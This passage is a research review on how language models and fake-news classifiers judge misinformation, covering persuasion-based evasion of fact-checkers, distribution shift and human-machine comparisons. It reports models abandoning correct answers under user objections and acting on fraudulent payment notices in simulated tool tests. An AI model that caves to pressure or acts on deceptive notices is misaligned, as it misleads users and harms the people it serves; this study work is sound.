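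The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, with GPT-4o mini calling 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. They mislabeled reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets, which Loru and colleagues attribute to training data in which extreme rhetoric and misinformation occur together.

Each model also listed keywords that explained its rating, keywords from the page that had decided it, and keywords that summarised the content. The summary keywords overlapped a good deal between reliable and unreliable sites, so the sites covered similar topics. The deciding keywords differed much more. Terms like "trump", "biden" and "deep state" appeared with unreliable ratings, and "local news" appeared with reliable ones.

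The keywords fit the idea that ratings rest on word associations, but they don't prove it. The model produces them along with the verdict, so they may be a plausible explanation of the rating without having caused it. Some, such as "misinformation", only restate the label. A better test, like the paired tests, would remove "deep state" from a page and check whether the rating changed.

Removing the page gave stronger evidence. Given only the site's address, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored an F1 of 0.78, against 0.86 with the page, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 against 0.79. The content therefore added little to GPT-4o mini's score. The model presumably relied on the outlet's reputation, as reflected in its training data. That is also an association, but a fairly good one that has little to do with tone. It does not help when a false story appears on a site the model has never come across.

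Language models appear to rely on more than famous names when they rate individual items. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had three models from 2024 rate 490 fact-checked false claims and 466 credible news items on a seven-point scale. The credible items scored 2.1 to 2.4 points higher. Removing quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians from the false claims hardly changed the gaps.

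The models may still not have been judging facts, because the false claims and the news items came from different sources and differed in format. GPT-4o-mini's gap here was 2.43 points, but it was only 0.77 on Guo and colleagues' claims about events after its training. Some of the larger gap probably arose because the two collections are easy to tell apart.

### One claim or a running argument

A classifier that screens posts processes each one once, but a user can repeatedly dispute a language model's answer in a conversation, which tests whether the model keeps that answer.

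*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how a small Qwen model and a small Llama model responded to a single objection to their answers, made in one of four styles. The table gives the share of correct answers that turned wrong, combining all the episodes for each model (about 160 per cell).

| Kind of objection | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | 38% |
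| Emotional | 38% | 52% |
| Appeal to authority | 38% | 37% |
| Appeal to what others think | 42% | 45% |
| All four | 41.8% | 43.1% |

Emotional pressure worked better than a simple objection on Llama but worse on Qwen. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and these findings don't support a general rule that emotion persuades language models.

When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led to the right one in only 12.5% of Qwen's episodes and 14.0% of Llama's. If a model like Qwen got 80 of 100 questions right and a user objected to every answer, it would lose about 33 correct answers and gain two or three, ending up with 49 or 50.

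*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested six models with repeated persuasion and found that their resistance varied widely. GPT-4o mini (2024) resisted best. With Llama 3.2 3B (2024), 82.5% of the changes of answer came at the first persuasive turn. Asking models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade, although their confidence tended to decline before they changed their answers. After further training on failed cases, GPT-4o mini was 98.6% robust and Mistral 7B had improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%.

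Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a model acting as a legal judge should respond to good arguments but not side with whichever advocate speaks best. They test models on split appeal-court decisions, where competent experts disagreed and there is no known correct answer. Fact-checking usually has one, so researchers can compare how many errors a model corrects with how many new ones it makes, as the Qwen and Llama test did.

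Arguments can also help models judge whether a claim is true. In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) gave older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) claims along with arguments that people had written for and against them. The models judged the claims more accurately than they did without the arguments. People who dispute a rumour often mention a fact that a model can use. However, one of the two collections contained only misinformation, so a model could have improved on it merely by becoming more suspicious.

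### Size and reasoning

Larger models tend to be harder to mislead, though not in every family. In Du and colleagues' test, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false statements less often as they got bigger, and the smallest Gemma 3 chat model followed nearly all of them. Qwen3 chat models followed false statements at a high rate at every size, up to 30 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest that models with more parameters store more knowledge, which they can weigh against the user's statement. If so, size should help least with claims about recent events.

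Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions usually made it less likely to accept falsehoods. The main exception was Qwen3 8B, whose instruction-tuned version accepted falsehoods 18 points more often than the base version.

Some models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that turning reasoning on made models more resistant to misleading information from other models but also more persuasive, so a reasoning model that is wrong may do more harm to others. Most of the paper's tasks were structured and took a single turn. In *TEMPER*, emotional wording in quantitative problems had a relatively small effect on OpenAI's reasoning models.

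Reasoning can't make up for facts a model lacks. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without search, ordinary models scored a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did little better than their ordinary counterparts. Where there was a gain, it averaged about 0.06, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than the plain version. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the six-point scale is hard partly because the difference between "mostly true" and "half true" is a matter of judgment.

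Kanaan and colleagues gave five models 196 false notices, such as a request to pay a fee, along with simulated tools for acting on them. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest general-purpose model in the persuasion tests, was the hardest to deceive. It took the harmful action in 48% of cases, compared with 91% to 99% for the other four models, which were smaller and older. Asking it to rate the notice's credibility before acting reduced that to 29%.

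Even then it acted on 27% of the notices that it had just rated untrustworthy. Adding the usual signs of a scam lowered the models' credibility ratings but did not reliably stop the harmful actions. Wording can therefore change a model's rating without much changing its behaviour, which a test that records only ratings would miss. A warning about false notices reduced Gemini's harmful actions further, from 29% to 7%, but its correct responses to genuine notices fell from 89% to 48%. Warnings can likewise make people more suspicious but less discerning.

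### How much search helps

In principle, a model that can look up a claim no longer needs to guess from its style. DeVerna and colleagues found that search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact's own articles worked better still, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90.

But those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy the label. Search gave a similar advantage, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that supplied the correct label. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test claims that nobody had checked yet. For those claims, a model has to weigh raw evidence, and wording could matter most.

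Models also don't always use their search tools well. The Gemini 2.0 models with search did worse than those without, and almost never cited a page. DeVerna and colleagues used search tools from early 2025, so neither the GPT gain nor the Gemini failure is a good guide to the tools of December 2026. Their experiment also did not vary the wording of the claims. When Ou and colleagues reworded claims, systems that search the web became much less accurate.

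Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) checked 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of claims paired with archived web pages. In one condition the researchers gave the judge model the complete evidence, so the remaining errors arose after retrieval. In one case the judge's written reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but the system then applied its safeguards and returned the wrong verdict.

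## People and machines compared

Most of the studies described so far tested either people or machines. A few gave both the same items.

### Accuracy on the same items

In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026) gave posts from X to four OpenAI models and to students at the University of Bristol. The posts came from MuMiN, a collection whose labels are based on fact-checkers' verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo (2024) labelled 67.2% of the posts correctly, and a panel of 18 students labelled 70.1% correctly. The researchers did not vary the wording of the posts, so the study compares only accuracy.

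The gap between the model and the students means very little. All the published model scores are consistent with a test of 61 posts, on which 2.9 percentage points is less than two posts. One table gives GPT-4 Turbo 72.1% when it reasoned step by step, which would put it ahead of the panel, but the paper's abstract gives 67.2% for the same method. The researchers also chose the 18 panel members out of 25 partly because they had done well on these posts.

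Neither the student panel nor the model clearly beat the simple rule of calling every post misinformation. The models' scores imply that 44 of the 61 posts were misinformation, so this rule would have scored 72.1%. The paper reports that 88% of the posts were misinformation, which doesn't fit its own scores and would raise the rule's score to 88%. The students and the model both erred mainly by flagging factual posts as misinformation. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 12 of the 17 factual posts, and the panel's published scores imply that it flagged about four-fifths of them.

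The paper also describes three posts that the annotators generally flagged and the models missed. One was a sarcastic allegation about a politician. Another recommended raw vegetable juice for serious illness, and the models treated it as a personal story. The third was a pregnancy claim that read like an expression of surprise. These posts suggest that models can miss false claims written in a chatty tone, but the researchers chose them because the models had done badly on them, so they don't show how often this happens.

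By contrast, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Detects Better?* that models were generally more accurate than people, though weaker at assessments that called for reasoning. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and 251 people using a set of 346 questions that involved misleading content or errors of fact, common sense, reasoning or logic. This study also compared accuracy without testing plain and emotional versions of the same error.

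The two results are compatible. A question containing a factual mistake mostly tests knowledge, and a large language model has been trained on far more text than any student has read. The meaning of a post on X may depend on sarcasm or on events that the text doesn't mention. Whether people or models do better therefore depends a lot on which items the researchers pick.

### Different cues, equally poor results

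Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, examined how people and models reached their answers. They took 25 real Amazon reviews and had OpenAI's o1 write 25 fake ones. Then 288 British adults and seven leading models of early 2025 judged whether a person or an AI had written each review. This differs from judging truth, since a person can write a false review.

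| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.8% | 35.6% to 50.0% |
| Fake reviews identified | 35.8% | about 9% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 67 | 86 |

Guessing would have scored 50%. People tended to call glowing reviews fake. The more stars a real review gave, the fewer people accepted it as real (a correlation of −0.72), and the more stars a fake review gave, the more people caught it (0.75).

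The models were more likely to judge a review real if it was long. This made them more accurate on longer real reviews (0.85) but less accurate on longer fakes (−0.47). Length was a misleading cue in this test because the fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36. One model, Grok-3, classified all 50 reviews as real.

Positive tone had no consistent relationship with the models' verdicts. The models were less likely to accept a real review when its tone was strongly positive, but more likely to accept a fake one. With 25 reviews of each kind, this difference may be noise, or it may be due to something else that varies with tone, such as length. Meng and colleagues measured tone, star ratings and length in existing reviews without changing them, so the correlations can't show that any of these caused a verdict.

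### Changing the wording for both

No published study seems to have had both people and machines judge the accuracy of the same true and false claims in plain wording and in emotional or persuasive wording, though several come close.

In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), the same people judged misinformation written by humans and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's versions could be harder to spot even when the meaning was the same, which shows that style alone can affect people. But the study tested ChatGPT's style, not a particular emotion or technique. Borah and colleagues gave models people's arguments about a claim, and also had people judge claims after reading a model's arguments. In the second experiment, the arguments changed while the claim stayed the same. In optional notes, people often explained their verdicts by their own experiences or circumstances, which a model doesn't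 have.

The closest test of persuasive wording comes from medicine, where "spin" is reporting that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. In 2014, Boutron and colleagues took 30 summaries of cancer trials in which the treatment had failed to show a significant benefit on the trial's main measure. They rewrote each summary without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length. For example, "at least as effective as comparator B" became "not more effective than comparator B". They also asked cancer specialists to rate how beneficial the treatment would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same summaries to put that question to 22 language models.

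Spin raised the specialists' ratings by 0.71 points and the models' ratings by 3.38 on average. All 22 models' ratings shifted more than the specialists' did. Some of the gap may come from models using more of the scale, but that alone probably doesn't explain an almost fivefold difference.

When asked directly whether a summary contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) was right 97% of the time. But even the models that scored above 80% were swayed by spin more than the specialists were when rating the treatment. When a single prompt asked first whether the summary contained spin and then how good the treatment was, the average effect fell to 1.14 points. Telling the models whether the summary contained spin reduced the effect less, to 1.94 points.

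These results have three limitations. Removing spin sometimes changed the facts in the summary as well as the tone. In one pair, the original reported a favourable result for a subgroup of patients, while the neutral version gave the non-significant result for all patients. The comparison group consisted of specialists, who know what a trial summary should contain, so ordinary readers might have done no better than the models. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

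Spin is calm and professional in tone, which may be why it misled the models. In the tests on news articles, small models tended to label emotional text as fake, and spin lacks the emotional wording that would trigger that label.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, changed the emotional intensity of arguments directly. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German from parliamentary debates, an online debating site and a set written by volunteers or paid writers. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the calm one. Five people and 11 language models judged which argument in each pair was more convincing.

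Changing the emotion left people's verdicts unchanged in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. When verdicts changed in the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In a German set about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. The models looked similar on average. Their verdicts stayed the same in 48% to 68% of cases, and for nearly all of them emotion helped more often than it hurt.

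The similarity did not hold for individual items. Chen and Eger checked whether each model's verdict, and the way it shifted with emotion, matched the majority of the human judges. Macro F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, where guessing among the three possible answers would give about 0.33. GPT-4o usually matched people best, and larger models generally did better than small ones.

Some of this mismatch comes from disagreement among the human judges. All five agreed on at most 16% of the items in any collection, so there was often no firm human verdict for a model to match. The paper doesn't report how well one judge predicts the majority of the others, which would be a useful comparison. An argument can also be convincing whether or not its claims are true. Finally, the study didn't include a neutral paraphrase, so some of the changed verdicts probably reflect ordinary inconsistency in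 both people and models.

### Six techniques in two experiments

Without a direct test of people against machines, the closest comparison comes from two separate studies. Bruns and colleagues measured how seven persuasion techniques changed Europeans' agreement with climate claims, and Leite and colleagues measured how often persuasive rewrites got false claims past RoBERTa. Six of the techniques appear in both studies. Leite and colleagues left out the seventh, the false dilemma, because only 17 of the 30 such rewrites they checked kept their original label.

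The human column below shows how much agreement with false claims changed compared with plain wording, in points on a six-point scale. The other columns show RoBERTa's evasion rates.

| Technique | People: change in agreement | FEVER, claim alone | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim alone | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | +0.172 | 35% | 7% | 40% | 4% |
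| Appeal to popularity | +0.013 | 30% | 5% | 45% | 6% |
| Casting doubt | −0.051 | 18% | 1% | 27% | 3% |
| Loaded language | −0.105 | 27% | 4% | 31% | 3% |
| Name-calling | −0.174 | 12% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| Conversation killer | −0.192 | 3% | 1% | 9% | 1% |

The six techniques rank in a very similar order for people and for RoBERTa without evidence. Appeals to authority helped false claims with both, while name-calling and conversation killers helped them least. On FEVER, the two orders differ only in that casting doubt and loaded language swap places. Only six of the 720 possible orders are this close to the human one, so the chance of such a match would be one in 120 if the orders were unrelated. On FEVEROUS, authority and popularity also swap places, which raises that chance to one in 60.

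The human order isn't exact, since some neighbouring effects are too close to separate. But it was nearly the same when Bruns and colleagues also asked participants how convincing they found each statement. For false statements, the only change was that casting doubt moved just ahead of popularity.

One explanation for the match is that the techniques at the top add apparent support. "Experts confirm" and "everyone agrees" sound like reasons to believe a claim. An insult or "It's that simple" adds no support and may put the reader off. RoBERTa could have picked up a similar pattern from its general training or the claims it was trained on, though neither study tested this.

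There are also clear differences. Loaded language lowered people's agreement with false claims, yet it caused RoBERTa to miss 27% to 31% of them when the model had no evidence. Appeals to popularity had almost no effect on people but were one of the two most effective techniques against the classifier. Giving the classifier evidence largely removed its weakness to these techniques. The people saw no evidence, but most already had views on the climate.

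The columns also measure different things. The human figures can be negative, but an evasion rate can't, because it doesn't count the errors that a rewrite corrects. A conversation killer with an evasion rate of 3% may therefore have made RoBERTa more likely overall to flag text as misinformation, just as it made people more suspicious. Leite and colleagues also report no evasion rate for neutral paraphrases, so part of each machine figure may come from rewording alone.

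The tasks also differed, since people rated the underlying claim in plain words and RoBERTa had to label the persuasive sentence itself. The human study covered climate change, while RoBERTa was tested on Wikipedia topics. The same technique name can also cover quite different wording, because Bruns and colleagues wrote their own phrases and a language model wrote the phrases used to test RoBERTa.

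The table supports the modest conclusion that appeals to authority deserve attention in both people and claim-only classifiers. It can't show which of the two is more easily fooled, because 0.172 points of agreement can't be converted into a percentage of changed verdicts.

The comparison is even rougher for true claims, because sabotage rates in the machine test are available only as an average over 15 techniques. People's agreement fell more for true claims (0.149 points) than for false ones (0.039 points). RoBERTa with evidence also made far more errors on true claims than on false ones.

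### What different errors are worth

If people and machines make different mistakes, combining them could catch more false claims than either would alone. Suppose a person and a classifier each miss 25 of every 100 false claims, and a platform flags any claim that either one rates as false. If their errors are unrelated, only about 6 false claims get through (0.25 × 0.25), but if they miss exactly the same claims, all 25 do.

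Wording that misleads both classifiers and human readers makes their errors overlap. Suppose half of the false claims are plainly worded and half cite an authority, and a classifier and a reader each miss 10% of the plain claims and 40% of the others. Each misses 25% overall. If their errors are independent within each half, both miss 1% of the plain claims and 16% of the claims that cite an authority, which is 8.5% of the total. If their errors were independent across all the claims, both would miss 6.25%. A writer who cited an authority in every false claim would get 16% of them past both.

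The six-technique table is weak evidence of this sort of overlap because it gives averages for each technique rather than human and model verdicts on the same claims. Chen and Eger found that people and models can react alike on average and still disagree about particular items. To measure the overlap, researchers would need a human and a model verdict on each claim. They could then compare the share of claims that both got wrong with the share expected if the errors were unrelated.

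Combining human and machine judgments also doesn't help if neither can reliably tell real from fake, even when they make different errors. In the test on reviews, people and models relied on different cues. If their verdicts were independent, flagging a review whenever either a person or a typical model judged it fake would catch about 42% of the fakes and wrongly flag about 46% of the real reviews.

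Using a model as a filter has similar problems. Wojtczak and colleagues suggest letting a model screen posts first and sending the harder cases to people, but they didn't test it. If GPT-4 Turbo filtered their data, reviewers would still have to read 48 of the 61 posts and would never see 8 of the 44 false ones. The model's confidence would also be an unreliable guide to which cases are hard, because it tracked accuracy fairly well on questions about a post's content (a correlation of 0.72) but much less well on questions about the writer's intent (0.33).

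Averaging two judges' ratings can give a more biased result than using one judge alone if the other has the same bias more strongly. Spin raised the cancer specialists' ratings by 0.71 points. If a specialist's rating counted equally with that of an average model, spin would raise the combined rating by about 2.05 points. With the prompt that asked about spin first, the increase would be 0.93 points, still more than for the specialist alone.

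A more promising way to divide the work would have people review only the claims that an evidence-based classifier rejects. The main weakness of these classifiers is that they reject true claims that are worded persuasively. Persuasive wording only slightly reduced people's agreement with true climate claims, so reviewers might recover many of the true claims that the classifier rejected. Nobody has tried this with the persuasion techniques, and reviewers would need time to read the evidence.

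One study, Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, measured the effect of giving people a machine's opinion. In Rome, 76 people judged 30 short news items, 10 in each of three phases, and earned money for correct answers. People wrote the false items in the first phase, and ChatGPT wrote those in the other two. In the last phase, each item also came with an AI's estimate, obtained from xAI's Grok, of the probability that it was true.

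Average accuracy did not change significantly when people could see the AI estimates, but they rejected more true items, so seeing the estimates seems to have made them more suspicious. Whatever their politics, people ignored estimates that did not strongly favour either answer. They were more likely to accept false news that suited their political views and to reject true news that didn't, and this tendency grew stronger when they could see the estimates.

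The AI probably had limited room to help the participants, whose average earnings imply that they were right about 81% of the time across the experiment. Manghi did not tell them how accurate the AI was, so they had no good way to decide how much to trust it. Because everyone went through the phases in the same order, with different news items in each, the rise in suspicion could partly reflect the items or tiredness. Manghi did not vary the tone of the items, so the experiment does not show whether a machine's estimate would help people more when a claim is emotionally or persuasively worded.

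## Tests on new dates, topics, publishers and platforms

Most of the classifier tests described so far deliberately changed the wording of a text. A classifier can also fail on unaltered text, because the news it receives in use differs from the news in its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

Sometimes only the mix of material changes, such as when false items make up 5% of a feed instead of half. In other cases, such as the earlier crisis example, the link between tone and truth also changes, even though nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

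The shift studies below did not measure the effect of tone separately, so whatever they imply about emotional text is an inference.

### Six kinds of unfamiliar news

For the benchmark in *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on part of their 4.2 million articles. They then compared its score on held-out articles of the same kind with its score on articles that differed from the training articles in one chosen way.

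The researchers trained classifiers on articles from one year and tested them on articles from the same publishers in other years. To test an unfamiliar event, they excluded every article with COVID-19 keywords from the training data. In other tests they excluded the smallest topics, the publishers with the fewest articles, all the left-leaning or all the right-leaning outlets, or one type of unreliable outlet.

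They scored the classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive than F1 to the share of unreliable articles in the test:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of unreliable and reliable articles that the classifier flags, and FN and TN are the numbers of unreliable and reliable articles that it passes. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The earlier classifier that flagged 80 of 1,000 posts and caught 60 of the 100 false ones would score 0.64.

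| What was unfamiliar in the test | MCC on familiar material | MCC on unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Year | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

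The classifier's scores were already modest on familiar material, mainly because it missed many unreliable articles. They fell most when it was tested on right-leaning outlets after training only on centrist and left-leaning ones. On a balanced test with equal error rates for both labels, an MCC of 0.56 corresponds to 78% accuracy and an MCC of 0.19 to about 60%.

Differences in publishers seem to affect classifier scores more than the passage of time. Classifiers trained on data from 2020, 2021 or 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 when tested on any of those three years, but no classifier trained on a year after 2017 scored above 0.34 on 2017 data. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that differences between the yearly collections explain this gap, because the years with similar scores also share more publishers.

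The classifier's performance did not drop on COVID-19, a frightening event it had never seen, which seems encouraging for disaster reporting. However, each article was labelled according to its publisher, so a classifier that had learned how reliable outlets usually write could label their pandemic coverage correctly without judging any claim about the virus. Verhoeven and colleagues tested how easily a model could recognise individual publishers and found an MCC of only 0.18, so memorised house styles can't fully explain the result. Recognising types of outlet might still explain much of it. We therefore can't infer much about how the classifier would handle a frightening true report from a small local paper.

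Accuracy also varied with an outlet's politics. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated that the classifier was right about 93% of the time for reliable centrist outlets, 86% for reliable left-leaning ones and 79% for reliable right-leaning ones. Emotional writing was more common in partisan outlets, so the classifier may have been penalising honest but heated reporting. It could just as well have been reacting to political vocabulary.

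The benchmark counts satirical publishers as unreliable, but the classifier's estimated accuracy on them was only 7% for left-leaning publishers and 14% for right-leaning ones. Satire was relatively joyful and surprised in tone, so the classifier may have learned to associate anger with unreliable news. Its training data may also have included too little satire.

Training on a wider range of publishers helped. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher of each reliability class in the training data, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5. Each training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles, so the large amount of text didn't make up for having so few publishers.

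Verhoeven and colleagues also tried general-purpose models. Llama 3 8B, given no task-specific training, scored 0.25. On a sample of 28,000 articles, two reasoning models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek's reasoning model, scored 0.46 and 0.52, while the fine-tuned classifiers scored 0.41. In their written reasoning, the two models often referred to the reputations of the people and outlets quoted in an article. The articles date from 2017 to 2022, so the models probably already knew about many of the events, and the researchers warn that this kind of test may overestimate how well the models would handle new material.

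### What a 99% score can hide

This problem is most extreme when all of a collection's reliable articles come from one publisher. One heavily used example is the "Fake and Real News" collection, also known as ISOT, which pairs 21,417 real articles from Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 98% on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines where those scores come from.

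Some of the collection is trivially easy to classify. A program given only each article's subject tag, with none of the text, got an F1 of 1.000 because no tag appears in both classes. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles. When the articles were split at random, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

Removing all three giveaways lowered the F1 score of a simple classifier based on words and word pairs only from 0.994 to 0.981. When Verma also deleted the 1,000 single words that the classifier relied on most, it still scored 0.926. Deleting a list of emotional words can't remove the difference between the classes, because it lies in general editorial style and is spread over thousands of small cues.

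Verma then trained the classifier on one set of subjects, mostly politics, and tested it on others, including world news and the Middle East. F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Most of this fall occurred because the test subjects contained a smaller share of fake articles, so the same rate of false alarms lowered precision more. After Verma resampled the test set to restore the original share of fake articles, F1 was 0.943.

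The simple classifier's average precision, which summarises precision across all cutoffs and equals 1 for perfect ranking, still fell by 5.2 points. DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, did better than the simple classifier on familiar subjects but far worse on new ones. It lost 12.9 points of average precision, and its F1 was 0.689 even with the share of fakes restored. It had scored 0.9995 on held-back articles from the training subjects, so a developer would have had no warning of the drop.

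Tests on articles from a different period showed almost no loss, consistent with the weak effect of time in *Yesterday's News*. The worst result came from LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements. Verma's three classifiers had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 on it, where 0.5 is chance, and none beat always guessing the more common label. LIAR is a harsh test for classifiers trained on full articles because length and format change too, but a classifier that had learned much about truth should still have done better.

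Verma didn't measure emotion. But if "real" means "written like Reuters", a true, fearful, first-person account of an earthquake would look unlike every real article in the training data. This is my guess, and a few hundred verified eyewitness reports would be enough to test it.

Large language models also detect false claims less accurately on new datasets, even when researchers read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) describes how to compute a "direction" in a model's internal numbers that separates false claims from true ones. Directions computed from AVeriTeC, whose claims depend on retrieved evidence, lost up to 20% of their accuracy on another collection. Directions computed from two collections of plain statements lost 5% to 10% when each was tested on the other collection. The models' representation of falsehood therefore depends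 partly on the dataset, though less so when the datasets are similar.

### Posts by ordinary people

News articles are also a poor substitute for what people write on social media. In *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, Belanger (2026) argues that many "social media" datasets contain a lot of text from professional news accounts. High scores on that text could hide weak performance on ordinary users' posts.

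To test this, Belanger collected 1,032 short English claims, half from users and half from news organisations, balanced by truth and by topic (health, politics and war). Nearly all came from the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social. Six language models with up to 70 billion parameters judged each claim twice, first with no examples and then with four labelled examples. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct verdict.

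| Subject | News, no examples | Users, no examples | News, four examples | Users, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 75.8% | 69.9% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Politics | 74.8% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 84.9% |
| War | 74.0% | 65.2% | 81.0% | 76.1% |

(The thesis gives slightly different figures for some of these in other chapters. The 65.2% for war is the value that fits its stated gap of 8.8 points.)

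Without examples, the models did worse on users' posts in all three subjects. Examples raised accuracy in every case, but they widened the gap for health, and for politics the models then did better on users' posts. The concluding chapter states that examples narrowed the gap for health, which contradicts the results chapter.

A gap like this is easy to miss in an overall score. If a health dataset were 80% news text, a model with the no-example figures above would be about 75% accurate overall but only 70% accurate on users' posts.

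For emotional text, the types of error matter more than the total. The language models labelled 32.0% of users' true claims as false, compared with 26.6% of news organisations' true claims. They also labelled 27.0% of users' false claims as true, compared with 23.8% for news organisations, so they were less accurate on both true and false claims from users.

Three fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, by contrast, rejected more true claims from users (27.8%) than from news (16.9%), but accepted fewer false claims from users (22.9%) than from news (27.4%). Much of the difference comes from a greater tendency to label users' claims false, as if sounding like a news organisation were evidence of truth. The test set had only about 77 true claims from each source, so the 11-point difference in rejected true claims could partly be due to chance.

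Belanger attributes the gap to differences in purpose. News reports pass on information, whereas users also share anxiety, signal which group they belong to and look for support, especially during a long health crisis. This is plausible, and political journalism that appeals to a partisan audience might explain why politics was the exception. But Belanger did not score the posts for emotion, and users' posts also differ from news in grammar, slang and how much context they give.

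If emotion is part of the reason, someone who posts "Our whole street is underwater and nobody is coming!!" during a flood could be at a disadvantage both as an ordinary user and as an emotional writer. No study here tested such posts. Belanger also left out ambiguous or uncheckable claims, and a post like this would often be impossible to check when it first appeared.

In Belanger's statistical model, the individual claim accounted for much more variance (1.32) than the choice of language model (0.09). Switching to another model of the same generation would therefore probably help less than changing which posts the system has to judge.

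### True news that a machine has edited

Classifiers also have to judge news written or paraphrased by language models. According to Lai's summary of a 2023 study by Su and colleagues, classifiers flagged fake news more readily when a language model had written it than when a person had, and they tended to misjudge true news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Su and colleagues took this bias against machine-written text as a sign that classifiers rely on shortcut cues.

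This matters more as newsrooms use language models to edit copy. If a machine wrote half the fake items but only 5% of the true ones in a classifier's training data, machine-like phrasing multiplies the odds that an item is fake by ten. If editors later run half of all true news through a language model, the phrasing becomes as common in true news as in fake and no longer helps to tell them apart, but the classifier still applies the factor of ten. It then gives a true story that the other cues favour by 4 to 1 a 29% chance of being true, and flags it.

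More recent results don't all show that machine editing makes detectors more likely to reject a text. In the tests on news articles, machine paraphrasing could also help a fake item pass, and SheepDog rejected machine-rewritten celebrity news in one test but not in another. Lai also cites a 2025 study by Wan and colleagues, which found that detectors perform much worse when shortcuts in sentiment, style, topic or perplexity mislead them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text's words are to a language model, and machine editing can change it without changing any fact.

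The old bias is therefore probably specific to classifiers trained when machine-written text was rarer. Retraining them on recent true news, some of it machine-edited, should weaken the bias, though the result would depend on which language models the editors used.

Detecting the machine text separately and correcting for it may not work well. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that detectors of AI-written text also lose accuracy on unfamiliar topics and on text from unfamiliar language models. Even after training on several collections at once, they scored far lower on unfamiliar material than on familiar material.

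Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), an independent measurement of misinformation on large platforms, found that only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person made the content. Labels also don't indicate whether the content is true.

Editing a true emotional report with a language model could make a classifier either more or less likely to label it fake. A model that tidies a survivor's account may remove wording that the classifier would have penalised, but add phrasing that the classifier associates with fakes. The net effect presumably depends on the classifier, and measuring it would require true emotional reports in both original and edited form.

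### Error rates of classifiers in use

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that misinformation detectors are not yet safe or reliable enough to deploy. Platforms already use mostly automated moderation, though it covers many things besides misinformation. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

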